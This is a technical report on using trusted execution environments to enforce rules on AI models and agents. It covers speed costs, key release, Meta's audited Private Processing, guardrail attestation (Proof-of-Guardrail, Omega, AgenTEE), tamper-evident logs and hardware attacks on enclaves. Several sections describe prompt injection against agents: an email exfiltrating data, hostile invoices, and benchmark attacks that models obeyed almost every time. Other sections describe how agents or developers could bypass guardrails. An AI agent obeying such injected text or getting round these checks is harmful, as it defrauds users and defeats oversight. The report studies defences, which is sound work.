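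Much depends on who runs the hypervisor. A company renting servers from a cloud provider might accept the provider's promise that only the company's enclave can use the accelerator. But an AI company that hosts its own service runs the hypervisor itself, so an auditor would have little more than the company's own promise.

### How much speed confidential mode costs

NVIDIA advertises AI inference (running a trained model) at up to 98% of normal speed. Its test used Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on a B300 server with Intel TDX. Throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. NVIDIA says it also measured the delay before the first word of an answer, but its published table omits it.

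That omission matters because Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), researchers at Mozilla Anonym, found a substantial delay on older hardware. They tested two models on a rented Google Cloud server for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. The average wait for the first token (a word or part of a word) rose by 21.8% for the smaller model and 27.8% for the larger one. Throughput fell less, by 15.0% and 17.5%. The paper gives the throughput gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed.

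Confidential mode slows the GPU far more when the system swaps models in and out, because it has to encrypt and decrypt the weights every time it loads them. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, measured 45 to 70% higher throughput with confidential mode off, so switching it on reduced throughput by about 31 to 41%.

Asad and Grunseid made the most detailed measurements. They are independent of NVIDIA, but they work at Confidential AI, which builds products on this technology, so they have an interest in the results. In the table, "in" and "out" are the prompt and answer lengths in tokens, and SGLang is a widely used program for serving models.

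| Hardware | Model and load | Loss of throughput | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| 1 H100 | Several models, swapped in and out | 31–41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, 16–64 requests at once, standard SGLang | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
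| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, 1–32 requests at once, modified SGLang | About 0% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once, 1,024 in, 2,048 out | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once, 1,024 in, 256 out | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |

Most of the loss on a single B200 came from the way the software gives the GPU its work. Every command crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, the serving program vLLM ran Qwen3.5-9B with eight requests at once and sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation:

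185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured step time grew by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, so the extra commands account for almost all of the increase. Software can avoid much of this delay by recording a long series of commands and sending them to the GPU together. In a synthetic test, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long when software sent the commands separately, but only 4% longer when it sent them together.

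Confidential mode also slows standard SGLang by making the GPU wait while each new token is copied back to the CPU. Normally, the GPU carries on with the next step during the copy. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, which cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as in normal mode. Their table entries for standard and modified SGLang use different models, so this measurement is better evidence for the fix than a comparison of the two entries.

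Software cannot remove the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs. Most of this traffic occurs while the GPUs process the prompt, so a long answer spreads the overhead over more tokens. A small safety classifier avoids the overhead because it fits on one GPU and has no such traffic to encrypt. A classifier that runs on several GPUs would seem to be the worst case if it processes a long prompt and returns a one-word verdict, because the overhead is spread over so few tokens.

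Wang and colleagues did not measure how much time each step took on the H100, so software may also account for part of the 15 to 18% overhead they found. They recommend reserving 15 to 25% more capacity for similar servers. The larger model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 normally, so a company that tested its service only under light load could underestimate how many GPUs it needs.

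### Releasing weights only to a filtered server

Key release can limit attack C if the broker sends the decryption key for the weights only to software that includes the filters. An operator can then copy the encrypted weights to an unfiltered server but cannot run the model there.

On a GPU server, the broker needs evidence about both the CPU and the GPU. In the version NVIDIA describes for Kubernetes clusters, the virtual machine sends the CPU's quote and the GPU's report, and the service that checks them may consult NVIDIA or Intel.

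Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the server software be a generic program that can load many different models and rarely needs to change. This is sensible for keeping weights secret, but a generic loader would also serve a model without a gateway in front of it. To enforce a policy, the loader must either contain the filters or accept requests only from an attested gateway.

The location of the key service determines who can get around it:

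| Where the key service runs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's account with the cloud provider | The provider may already support checks on enclaves | The provider, or a thief who takes over the account, can change the rules and decrypt the weights |
| The owner's own machine | The cloud provider cannot change the rules | The owner must build a secure service and protect its network connection |
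| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | It is hard to build, especially where enclaves have no permanent storage |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a thief who steals an administrator account at AWS, finds the encrypted weights in storage and, with "a simple policy edit", gains permission to decrypt them. Attestation doesn't help because no enclave is involved. They conclude that RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require a key service inside the enclave.

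If the company fixes a flaw in the gateway but leaves the old version's measurement on the broker's list, an attacker can start the old version and obtain the key with a valid quote. The attacker can then exploit the flaw to run the model without filters or copy the weights. The paper calls this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". To prevent it, the broker has to remove the old measurement as soon as the company withdraws the software.

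Even a perfect broker cannot protect weights that the operator already has. The result depends on who owns the model and who runs the servers:

| Arrangement | Can the operator run an unfiltered copy? |
|---|---|
| A customer runs a licensed model and the developer controls the key | No, as long as the enclave and the broker's rules hold |
| A cloud provider runs the servers for an AI company that controls the key | The provider cannot, but the AI company can |
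| An AI company runs its own model on its own servers | Yes |

An AI company could try to give up its own access to the unencrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss two ways to do this for models with dangerous capabilities. The company could encrypt the weights for the service and then destroy every unencrypted copy, or it could train the model inside a TEE, so that no unencrypted copy ever exists outside one.

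The slowdown from confidential training is known only on a small scale. Asad and Grunseid tested one machine with eight B200s and measured a slowdown of about 10 to 13% using 16-bit arithmetic. With the more compact 8-bit format, each training step took 24% longer. Training a leading model takes many machines, and in confidential mode they could not use direct transfers between network cards and GPU memory.

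Destroying the copies is cheaper but hard to prove. A quote can show that a particular server decrypted the weights inside an approved enclave, but it doesn't cover backups or the disks that held the weights during training. An outsider would need other evidence, such as inspections or records of where the files had been. The company would also have to give somebody else control of the broker's rules.

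### What outsiders can inspect in Meta's service

Private Processing aims to stop Meta from reading messages that users send to the service, by limiting which software the phone will accept and letting researchers examine that software. The design does not stop Meta from running the same models elsewhere without the output guard, because Meta owns the models and runs the servers.

| Item | Who can examine it |
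|---|---|
| Programs and virtual machine images | Eligible researchers |
| Lists of withdrawn releases | Eligible researchers |
| Identities of approved host machines | Eligible researchers |
| Model weights | Kept private |
| System prompts (standing instructions to the model) | Kept private |

The log also contains hashes of the private items, but hashes do not reveal the output guard's weights, which its decisions depend on. So an outside researcher who has studied every program in the service still cannot tell which answers the guard will reject. In 2025, Hess and colleagues wrote that Meta would share private items with outside firms under confidentiality agreements. In its current white paper, Meta says only that it maintains these items internally.

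Keeping weights private also creates a technical risk, because a file described as a model might contain code. The auditors found that Meta's servers stored and loaded models as pickle files, a Python format that can run commands when opened. Such a file could have introduced code that no researcher had seen, despite Meta's promise that private items contain none. Meta resolved the problem.

Researchers also depend on Cloudflare to run the log honestly. Meta describes it as a simple log rather than one based on a Merkle tree, so it lacks the compact proofs a Merkle tree provides. The auditors reported this reliance on a single honest party as an informational finding, and Meta left it unresolved.

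### Preventing Meta from singling out one user

An attacker who has broken into one enclave gains little if requests reach it at random, but can do serious harm by sending a chosen person's requests to it. Meta therefore tries to route requests without identifying the sender. Fastly's relay removes the sender's IP address. Meta still has to limit how often each person uses the service, so it uses anonymous tokens.

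The phone obtains a token from Meta while logged in and spends it later without identifying itself. In the simplified protocol that Hess and colleagues describe, Meta's server has a secret key k and a public key Y = k·G, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. The phone chooses a random value x, turns it into a curve point H(x), and hides that point with a random mask r:

Phone sends: B = H(x) + r·G

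Server returns: S = k·B

Phone computes: T = S − r·Y = k·H(x)

When the phone spends the token, it sends x and a hash of x and T. The server can recompute T from x and its secret key, so it can verify that the token is genuine. The server received only the masked point B when it issued the token, so it should not be able to link the token to the user who received it.

The auditors found two ways to defeat this. Meta could have given one user a different public key and recognised that user later because the token worked only with the matching secret key. It could also have returned a random point to the chosen user, whose token would then fail in a recognisable way. The auditors recommended ways to ensure that every phone uses the same public key, and a proof that the server used the right secret key. A third weakness was that Meta could have varied the encryption keys for the relay from user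 to user. Phones now fetch those keys from Fastly's network. Meta resolved all three findings.

Some targeting is still possible because Meta receives traffic at roughly 100 locations around the world, and an insider could send all requests from one region to one data centre. The insider might then narrow down who sent a request by comparing when a phone collected a token with when somebody used it. Meta replied that such attacks would be difficult at full scale and that it planned to change how phones fetch tokens. The protection also fails if Fastly and Meta cooperate, which only their contract forbids.

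Anonymity limits the rules a gateway can enforce. Private Processing can apply the same filter to everyone and cap the number of requests. But allowing only licensed laboratories to ask certain questions would require a credential that proves the licence, and if very few people held that credential, they would be easier to single out.

### What the auditors found

Meta hired Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. Six consultants worked on it in February 2025 with full access to the source code, and assumed that Meta's own staff might be the attackers. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 findings, eight of them high-severity. Meta fully resolved 16 and partly resolved four. The eight it left open were all rated low-severity or informational.

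| High-severity finding | Status |
|---|---|
| Environment variables outside the measurement | Resolved |
| Hardware description (ACPI) tables outside the measurement | Resolved |
| Attestation without a freshness check | Resolved |
| Firmware version not checked against AMD's certificate | Resolved |
| No check of the GPU's attestation | Resolved |
| No enforced separation between log entries for different services | Resolved |
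| Attestation not tied to Meta's own machines | Partly resolved |
| Virtual machine images that outsiders cannot rebuild | Partly resolved |

"Resolved" is the auditors' judgement. The freshness fix still allowed the relay attacks that Sardar and colleagues found.

In the firmware finding, WhatsApp compared the firmware version in the quote with a minimum, but the firmware itself had supplied that version number. According to Trail of Bits, an attacker who had compromised old firmware could report a newer version, and researchers had already published ways to extract keys from old firmware. The phone now checks the quote against AMD's certificate for the chip's signing key, which also includes the version and which compromised firmware cannot forge.

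The auditors found that somebody could have bought a server, physically extracted its key and diverted WhatsApp users to it. Meta now publishes the identities of its approved machines in the log. This makes an unknown chip easier to detect, but it does not show who has had physical access to a listed one. The auditors recommended records of each chip's custody and seals that reveal tampering.

Researchers can examine the published images but cannot rebuild them from public source code. Hess and colleagues advised Meta to publish as much source code as possible and to work towards reproducible builds. They also wanted an outside reviewer to inspect any release that Meta could not publish promptly.

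The auditors did not attempt physical attacks or review AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware, and they recommended another review of GPU attestation once Meta had finished building it. Meta commissioned a second security and privacy assessment of the same summarisation service, which is covered in NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025).

The most important exclusion from the audit's threat model for policy enforcement is the use of prompt injection to bypass the AI guardrails. In prompt injection, a user writes text designed to make a model ignore its instructions.

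## Enforcing rules on AI agents and proving that a guardrail ran

Prompt injection does more damage when the model can act. An AI agent is a program that lets a language model work through a task in steps. The model chooses an action, and the program carries it out and returns the result so the model can choose the next one. Suppose the company that runs the gateway offers an agent that reads a customer's email, finds invoices and pays them. An invoice could contain a hidden instruction to send the money to a different account. If the agent followed it, the attacker would get the money even if the gateway, the agent and the model all matched their expected measurements.

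### What agents add

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) explains why the usual methods of securing cloud services fit agents poorly. An ordinary service handles data according to fixed code, whereas an agent's model chooses what to do with the data, and anything the model reads can influence that choice. An agent's permissions are also less precise. When one cloud service calls another, it presents a credential that lists what it may do, but an agent gets many of its permissions as sentences in a prompt, which the model cannot reliably tell apart from similar sentences in a stranger's email.

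| What the agent has | How a TEE helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, such as a payment service | Keeps the agent's credentials from the operator | Hostile text persuades the agent to misuse a tool it may use |
| Stored memory from earlier tasks | Keeps the operator from reading memory inside the enclave | The host restores an old copy from disk, or a hostile instruction stays in memory and affects later tasks |
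| Third-party services | Can prove which code a service runs, if the service has its own TEE | A service with the right measurement returns false or hostile content |
| Other agents that take on part of the task | Can prove which code each agent runs | An agent along the way misreads or changes what the user asked for |

In the EchoLeak exploit of 2025, a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without any action by the user. Running Copilot in an enclave would not have prevented this, because the assistant itself sent the data. Forough and colleagues add that the host can learn a lot from the traffic around an enclave, such as which tool an agent called and how many steps a task took.

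### How Proof-of-Guardrail works

Someone using another developer's agent normally cannot tell whether it has a guardrail. The developer could publish the whole agent for inspection, but its prompts and logic may be trade secrets. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prove that the guardrail ran while keeping the agent private.

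The service consists of a public wrapper program, f, which contains the guardrail and its settings, and the developer's private agent, s, which the wrapper receives as a secret input. For a user's input x, the wrapper produces the response r = f(x, s).

1. The developer starts an enclave from the public wrapper, and the hardware measures it.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the running enclave. The measurement does not cover the agent.
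3. A user sends an input. The wrapper runs the agent and applies the guardrail to what goes in and out, including tool calls.
4. The wrapper computes Hash(x, r) and asks the hardware for a quote that contains this hash and the wrapper's measurement.
5. The user receives the response and the quote, checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of the public wrapper, and recomputes the hash.

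The proof depends on reading the wrapper's code. If the code requests quotes only for responses that have been through the guardrail, a valid quote over a response means that the response went through the guardrail. Editing the guardrail changes the measurement, and an unguarded copy (attack C) can serve only people who do not ask for proof.

The relay attacks on attested TLS matter less here, because the quote covers the text of the exchange instead of a connection. The quote remains valid no matter who delivers the answer, and the user can pass both to an auditor to check offline. The design does not try to hide the conversation from the developer, who often runs the account the agent uses to talk to people.

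Jin and colleagues built a prototype with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and can chat on platforms such as Telegram. The agent runs in an AWS Nitro Enclave and uses OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A small proxy inside the enclave is OpenClaw's only route to a language model, so every prompt, tool call and output has to pass through the guardrail in the proxy.

The researchers tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe, and Loki is a fact-checker that extracts claims from an answer and searches the web for evidence. The prototype calls Llama Guard through an outside service, OpenRouter, so the quote covers the code that sends text to the classifier and acts on its verdict, but not the classifier's weights. Whoever hosts the classifier could return "safe" every time, and the quote would still be valid. The wrapper can check that it has reached the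 genuine service, but the user must decide whether to trust that service. Meta avoids this problem in Private Processing by running its output guard on a confidential GPU.

### Detection, delay and cost

The researchers simulated three kinds of tampering, and verification caught every case: a changed line of guardrail code (10 trials), a changed byte in the attestation quote (100 trials), and a changed response (100 trials). These results confirm that the prototype uses hashes and signatures correctly. The researchers did not test whether a harmful answer could get past an unmodified guardrail.

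They measured delays on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages labelled for toxicity, and on FacTool-KBQA, a set of factual questions.

| Step | With the enclave | Without a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check, ToxicChat | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Writing the response, ToxicChat | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check, FacTool-KBQA | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
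| Writing the response, FacTool-KBQA | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |
| Making the quote | 98 ms | – | – |
| Checking the quote | 5 ms | – | – |

The paper reports an average increase of 34%, which appears to include the time needed to make the quote. The combined time for the guardrail, the response and the quote increases by 40.5% for ToxicChat and 28.1% for FacTool-KBQA, a mean of 34.3%. Without the quote, the mean would be 32%. These percentages are rough because the times varied widely. A ToxicChat response, for example, took 2,828 ± 1,663 milliseconds.

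The enclave needed an AWS server that costs $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month, whereas an ordinary server that can run OpenClaw costs $0.0104 an hour, or about $8 a month. The difference is mainly because the enclave needs enough memory to hold a Linux kernel, all the software and its working data. A company would hardly notice the extra cost, but small developers might, and the paper predicts that many agents will come from them.

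The researchers also ran the agent as a Telegram bot that offers proofs in the chat. This version hashes only the response, so the proof does not show which question the bot was answering. A developer could present a reassuring answer and its proof as the reply to a different question.

Another difficulty is that the attested text can differ from the answer the user sees. In the bot's sample conversation, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched token. To get a quote, the model writes its intended answer as the input to a tool call, and then writes an answer in the chat. The chat answer begins "No. You should not put the entire", while the attested text begins "No. Do not put the whole". The printed conversation may have been edited, but a user who hashed the chat answer as printed would get a mismatch. The bot also prints a line saying that the TEE check succeeded,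 but any bot could print that line, so the user has to check the quote itself.

### Why proof that a guardrail ran is not proof of safety

A guardrail can run exactly as published and give the wrong verdict. Jin and colleagues measured how often this happened in their own tests:

| Guardrail and label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, unsafe | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Llama Guard 3, safe | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
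| Loki, non-factual | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Loki, factual | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Precision is the share of items given a label that deserved it, and recall is the share of items deserving a label that got it. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

At this recall, Llama Guard would miss about 46 of every 100 unsafe items, and the developer could supply a valid proof for each of them. Loki often erred in the other direction, failing to classify 39% of factual items as factual. Even with a more accurate guardrail, the proof would show only that the guardrail ran.

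The second limit is that the private agent can bypass the guardrail if a flaw in the wrapper lets it run commands inside the enclave. The measurement would not change, because the hardware measures the wrapper but not the agent, which the developer loads afterwards. The agent could presumably also request a quote over an answer that the guardrail never checked. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper accept only prompts from the developer, not executable code. This may not be enough if the public wrapper itself gives the model a tool for running commands, because the developer can prompt the model to use it.

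A dishonest developer can also optimise against the guardrail. Its code must be public for users to verify it, so the developer can study it too. The developer can test thousands of phrasings in private until they find harmful answers that pass, then build an agent that writes that way. The paper gives the example of a financial news agent that presents valid proofs while misleading its users. A developer who can rerun the agent on the same question may not even need to do this, because they can repeat the question until a harmful answer passes and publish only that one.

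Keeping the guardrail's weights secret would make such testing harder, but it would also stop ordinary users from examining what they rely on. Jin and colleagues instead want users to demand proofs for guardrails that the research community recognises as best practice after testing them on shared benchmarks and trying to break them. Test results certified inside an enclave could support that recognition. If someone found a reliable way around a guardrail, the community would have to withdraw its approval, because proofs that the guardrail ran would still be valid.

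### Omega: many agents in one confidential virtual machine

Proof-of-Guardrail puts the guardrail and the agent in the same enclave, which is risky if the agent can run code. Giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine would separate them, but each machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's technology supports only about 500 per server. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, which runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine and isolates them from the software that enforces the rules.

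Omega uses a feature of AMD SEV-SNP that divides a confidential virtual machine into privilege levels. Software at a lower level cannot access the memory of software at a higher level without permission.

| Level | What runs there | Its job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | A small trusted monitor | Measures the other software as it starts and sets memory permissions |
| 1 | The agent platform and orchestrator | Start agents, check their tool calls, write the log, and handle the network and GPU |
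| 2 (lowest) | The agents and the model server | Do the actual work, each in its own sandbox |

Agents have no direct access to the network, so they must send a request to the orchestrator to call a tool or contact another agent. The monitor also contains the virtual TPM that records the boot measurements. This partly answers ANSSI's objection to virtual security chips supplied by the cloud provider, because the hardware measures this virtual TPM as part of the guest.

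Measuring everything for every task would be slow, since attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform and its GPU, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent. Omega therefore stores these measurements and takes new ones only for what changes between tasks (the input, the user's policy and the result), which takes about 0.2 seconds. The user receives a report that combines the new and stored measurements and includes the user's nonce. Like Proof-of-Guardrail, Omega ties the evidence to a particular answer, but its report also covers the agent's code and the model.

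Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, the verification tool that Hugenroth and colleagues used for attestable builds. They found that if a user accepts the report, a genuine copy of Omega computed the result. They assumed that CPU and GPU attestation work and that Omega has a secure attested channel to the registry from which it loads agents and models. The second assumption looks less safe now that researchers have found relay attacks on attested TLS.

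### Rules for tool calls

Omega's policies limit which services an agent may contact, which functions it may call there, with what arguments and how often. They can also require the user's approval. Omega translates the policies into Rego, the language Kata uses for its rules. The orchestrator checks each tool call and each message between agents before forwarding it. It does not apply these rules to the agent's requests to the model, because a bad plan has no outside effect until the agent acts on it.

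A rule for the invoice agent might look like this in Omega's language:

```
p :- endpointIs(s) ∧ isInList(s, approved_services)
     ∧ functionIs("pay_invoice")
     ∧ le(numCalls("pay_invoice"), 1)
     ∧ userAllows("pay_invoice")
```

The rule permits a payment only through an approved service, at most once, and with the customer's consent. If hidden text causes the agent to attempt to pay an invoice twice, the orchestrator refuses the second payment, provided the count includes the call under review. If the text causes the agent to attempt to pay a different account, the rule helps only if the customer notices. A better rule would also compare the account number with an approved list. If the rule's author misspelt the function's name inside numCalls, the count would stay at zero and the limit would never apply.

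The researchers tested the policies with MCPSecBench, a benchmark of attacks on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They ran 20 user prompts ten times for each kind of attack on OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B.

| Attack | What the hostile text asks for | Success without policies | Success with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Email a file of access keys to a stranger | 99.5% | 0% |
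| Repeated calls | Buy two guitars instead of one | 90% | 0% |
| Forbidden file | Read a file that the agent may not open | 100% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | Show the user's login details | 99.5% | 0% |
| Altered task | Add 1,000 to the amount of a transfer | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

The results support enforcing limits outside the model, since the model obeyed the hostile text almost every time. However, Bodea and colleagues wrote their own attacks for the benchmark, used mock tools, and defined a policy to match each attack. The zeros therefore show that the engine applies a suitable rule correctly, but not how often a policy's author would foresee the attack. In the last row, stopping the attack depends on the user noticing that a transfer of 125 dollars has become 1,125.

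Blocking an attack also does not ensure that the agent finishes its work. Without hostile text, GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts. Hostile text reduced this to 71.2%, and adding the policies raised it to 81%, because the model sometimes corrected itself after a refusal. For the smallest model tested, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 76%, 18.3% and 27.3%, so an attacker who cannot steal anything may still be able to keep such an agent from doing most of its work.

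Checking a policy took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model's work. In a separate test on simulated websites, Omega took 5 to 20% less time per step than a design with one confidential virtual machine per agent. On average, it was 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than ordinary containers, so the paper's claim that Omega "matches the performance of non-confidential deployments" is somewhat overstated. The clearest gain is in starting a new agent, which takes about 0.1 seconds.

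The prototype did not yet use AMD's privilege levels, and the researchers tested it without the trusted boot process. They estimated from a separate measurement that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. That estimate seems plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a hostile agent cannot break out of level 2 and reach the policy engine.

### AgenTEE: separate virtual machines on a user's device

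*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) runs the agent program, the model and any third-party app in separate confidential virtual machines, which communicate through memory that the device's operating system cannot read. It is designed for phones and other personal devices, where one company might supply the agent, another the model and a third a banking app, and none of them wants the others to see its code or secrets.

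AgenTEE uses Arm CCA, which can run several confidential virtual machines on one device. The user has to trust the firmware component that manages them, which has about 27,000 lines of code, but not the far larger hypervisor. Each virtual machine starts from a public image and gets its private parts, such as model weights or prompts, through key release from its owner.

| | Proof-of-Guardrail | Omega | AgenTEE |
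|---|---|---|---|
| Main adversary | A developer who skips the guardrail | The cloud operator and misbehaving agents | The device's system software, and suppliers who distrust each other |
| What it isolates | Guardrail and agent together, in one enclave | Agents from each other and from the policy engine, in one confidential VM | Agent, model and apps, each in its own confidential VM |
| Hardware in the tests | AWS Nitro Enclaves | AMD SEV-SNP with an NVIDIA H100 | A small Arm development board |
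| Where the model runs | Outside, through an API | Inside the protected boundary | Inside the protected boundary |
| Rules on tool calls | Part of the guardrail | A separate policy engine | Left to the agent's own code |

No commercial hardware with Arm CCA was available, so the researchers used a software prototype of CCA on a Radxa Rock 5B board. They compared AgenTEE with ordinary processes on the same board, using two small models and taking the median of nine queries. The largest increase in total time was 5.14%, from 93.45 to 98.25 seconds. The model's computing time rose by 6.57% in that test. They timed only the exchange between the agent and the model, so the time added by calling a third-party app in its own virtual machine is unknown. The board is slower than a modern phone, and real CCA chips may behave differently.

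AgenTEE could keep the software on a phone from editing the safety instructions in an agent's prompt. It offers less protection against the phone's owner, who has physical access to the device, because the design does not cover physical attacks. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of separation for enforcement, placing the policy checks and the audit log in a different confidential virtual machine from the agent's.

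### Logs that reveal tampering

Rules written in advance will miss some harmful actions, so an auditor also needs a reliable record of what the agent did. Omega records when agents start and stop and what tasks they receive. It also records every call to the model, a tool or another agent, and every decision by the policy engine. The orchestrator writes these entries from outside the agents' sandboxes, which is meant to prevent a hijacked agent from leaving out its own actions.

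A common way to make such a log tamper-evident is to chain the entries with the formula used for boot measurements. Suppose the invoice agent's log has four entries: the agent read an email, opened an invoice, tried to pay an unknown account and was refused, and paid the right account. If the operator deletes the third entry, the remaining three produce a different final value. The auditor must get the correct final value from inside the enclave, with a signature or quote, because otherwise the operator could delete the entry and recompute the chain.

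The operator could also cut off the end of the log or restore an older copy. Chaining alone does not reveal this kind of rollback. Omega's storage system numbers each entry using a trusted counter that only goes up, and encrypts the entry in a way that exposes changes. Omega uses the same system for the agents' long-term memory, where a rollback could erase a correction. The counter must keep its value when the machine restarts, and the host must not be able to reset it.

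Omega also sends the user the relevant part of the log with each result. The operator cannot take this copy back, and an auditor can later compare it with the full log. Omega writes entries to the log in batches to save time, so the host might destroy the most recent entries by stopping the machine before Omega writes them.

Even a complete log covers only what passed through the orchestrator. It can show that the agent asked a payment service to send 125 dollars and that the service reported success, but confirming where the money went would require the service's own records. The log also does not show why the agent made a request or whether the request served the customer. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by attesting an agent's observed actions, instead of its code, against limits derived from its task.

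## Software attacks on enclaves and their firmware

Logs, filters and key release all depend on the processor to keep the host out of the enclave and produce accurate attestation quotes. Researchers have defeated both protections many times using only software on the host. In each case, the attacker is a hostile host, which is the threat TEEs are meant to protect against.

The harm depends on which protection fails. If data leaks, an administrator can read users' prompts, but the gateway still applies its rules. If code stops executing correctly, the approved gateway may let a forbidden request through. If the administrator can forge a quote, they can replace the gateway without outsiders noticing.

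Most recent results concern AMD's EPYC server chips. The main generations that support SEV-SNP are Milan (based on AMD's Zen 3 design), Genoa (Zen 4) and Turin (Zen 5).

### Attacks on secrecy

AMD's memory encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext every time. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that a hypervisor can therefore recover some of the data by watching the ciphertext for repeated patterns. It can recover more if it can single-step the guest, interrupting it after every instruction. Researchers did this on AMD chips in 2023 with the SEV-Step tool. Intel TDX has a built-in countermeasure against single-stepping. The TDXdown attack bypassed that countermeasure in 2024, and Intel has since updated it.

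Two attacks from 2025, Heracles and Relocate-Vote, exploited how hypervisors manage memory. When a hypervisor moves a guest's page, the hardware decrypts it and re-encrypts it for the new address. David Lie of the University of Toronto told The Hacker News (2025) that a malicious hypervisor could learn recurring patterns by moving data repeatedly.

Asad and colleagues describe two features that AMD added in response. Ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory, and a setting in the guest's launch policy blocks the commands that move pages. The quote shows whether each is active, so a verifier can require them. Older chips lack ciphertext hiding, and it is optional on newer ones.

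Neither feature was designed for Skyfall, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google disclosed in November 2026. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that a failed attempt to start a virtual machine leaves part of its saved state in the processor's cache, where the hypervisor can read it through a timing leak. The researchers recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test machine, although they had modified its kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. *SKYFALL*, their summary of the work, says the attack also exposed decrypted microcode, the low-level code that controls how the processor carries out instructions. AMD lists a microcode fix dated 12 August and planned to send server makers the accompanying platform firmware in November.

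Leaked keys do more harm than leaked prompts. An administrator could forge log entries with the gateway's signing key, and might also use a disk key to rewrite stored settings that the gateway does not check against a measured hash.

### Attacks on correct execution

Interrupts are signals that tell a processor to stop and deal with an event. In two 2024 attacks, Heckler and WeSee, the hypervisor sent false interrupts, and the guest's kernel responded as if they were real. This let the host alter register values or redirect the program. AMD now offers modes that restrict the host to a single signal that an event has occurred. On current chips, the guest can also list the interrupts it will accept, and the hardware blocks the rest. Asad and colleagues note that the host can still delay interrupts.

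The 2023 CacheWarp attack exploited a faulty processor instruction that let the host discard data a guest had just written, so the guest went back to an older value. The researchers used this to break into encrypted virtual machines and gain higher privileges inside them. AMD issued a microcode update for Zen 3 and fixed the problem in Zen 4.

Researchers from the same German institute, the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, disclosed StackWarp in January 2026. According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), a host can move the guest's stack pointer, which a program uses to find its working data and to return after each function. The attacker needs control of the host and a second hardware thread running beside the victim. The team recovered an RSA private key from one faulty signature, bypassed password checks,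 and ran code in the guest's kernel. AMD released microcode fixes in July and October 2025.

AMD rated StackWarp's severity at only 4.6 out of ten, presumably in part because the attacker must already have administrator rights on the host. A low rating makes sense for ordinary servers, but the gateway's main adversary is an administrator with those rights.

Attacks on execution can defeat a policy without changing the measurement. If the gateway's classifier returns "unsafe", an administrator who can restore an older value or redirect the program before it refuses the request might get the request approved, and the quote would still be accurate. Researchers have not published such an attack on a policy engine, but skipping a password check is very similar.

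Hosts can also exploit data that the measurement omits. Before its audit, Meta's service omitted the ACPI tables from its measurement. Shen and Qin cite a 2025 attack that used such tables to run the host's code in a guest's kernel.

### Attacks on the truth of attestation

Processors accept microcode updates only if the manufacturer has signed them. Google found a flaw in AMD's signature check, CVE-2024-56161, that allowed an administrator on the host to load unauthorised microcode. heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* rates its severity at 7.2 and lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 server chips as affected. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* reports that AMD later added Zen 5. An attestation quote includes the microcode version, but that version is of little use if the processor will run microcode that AMD never signed.

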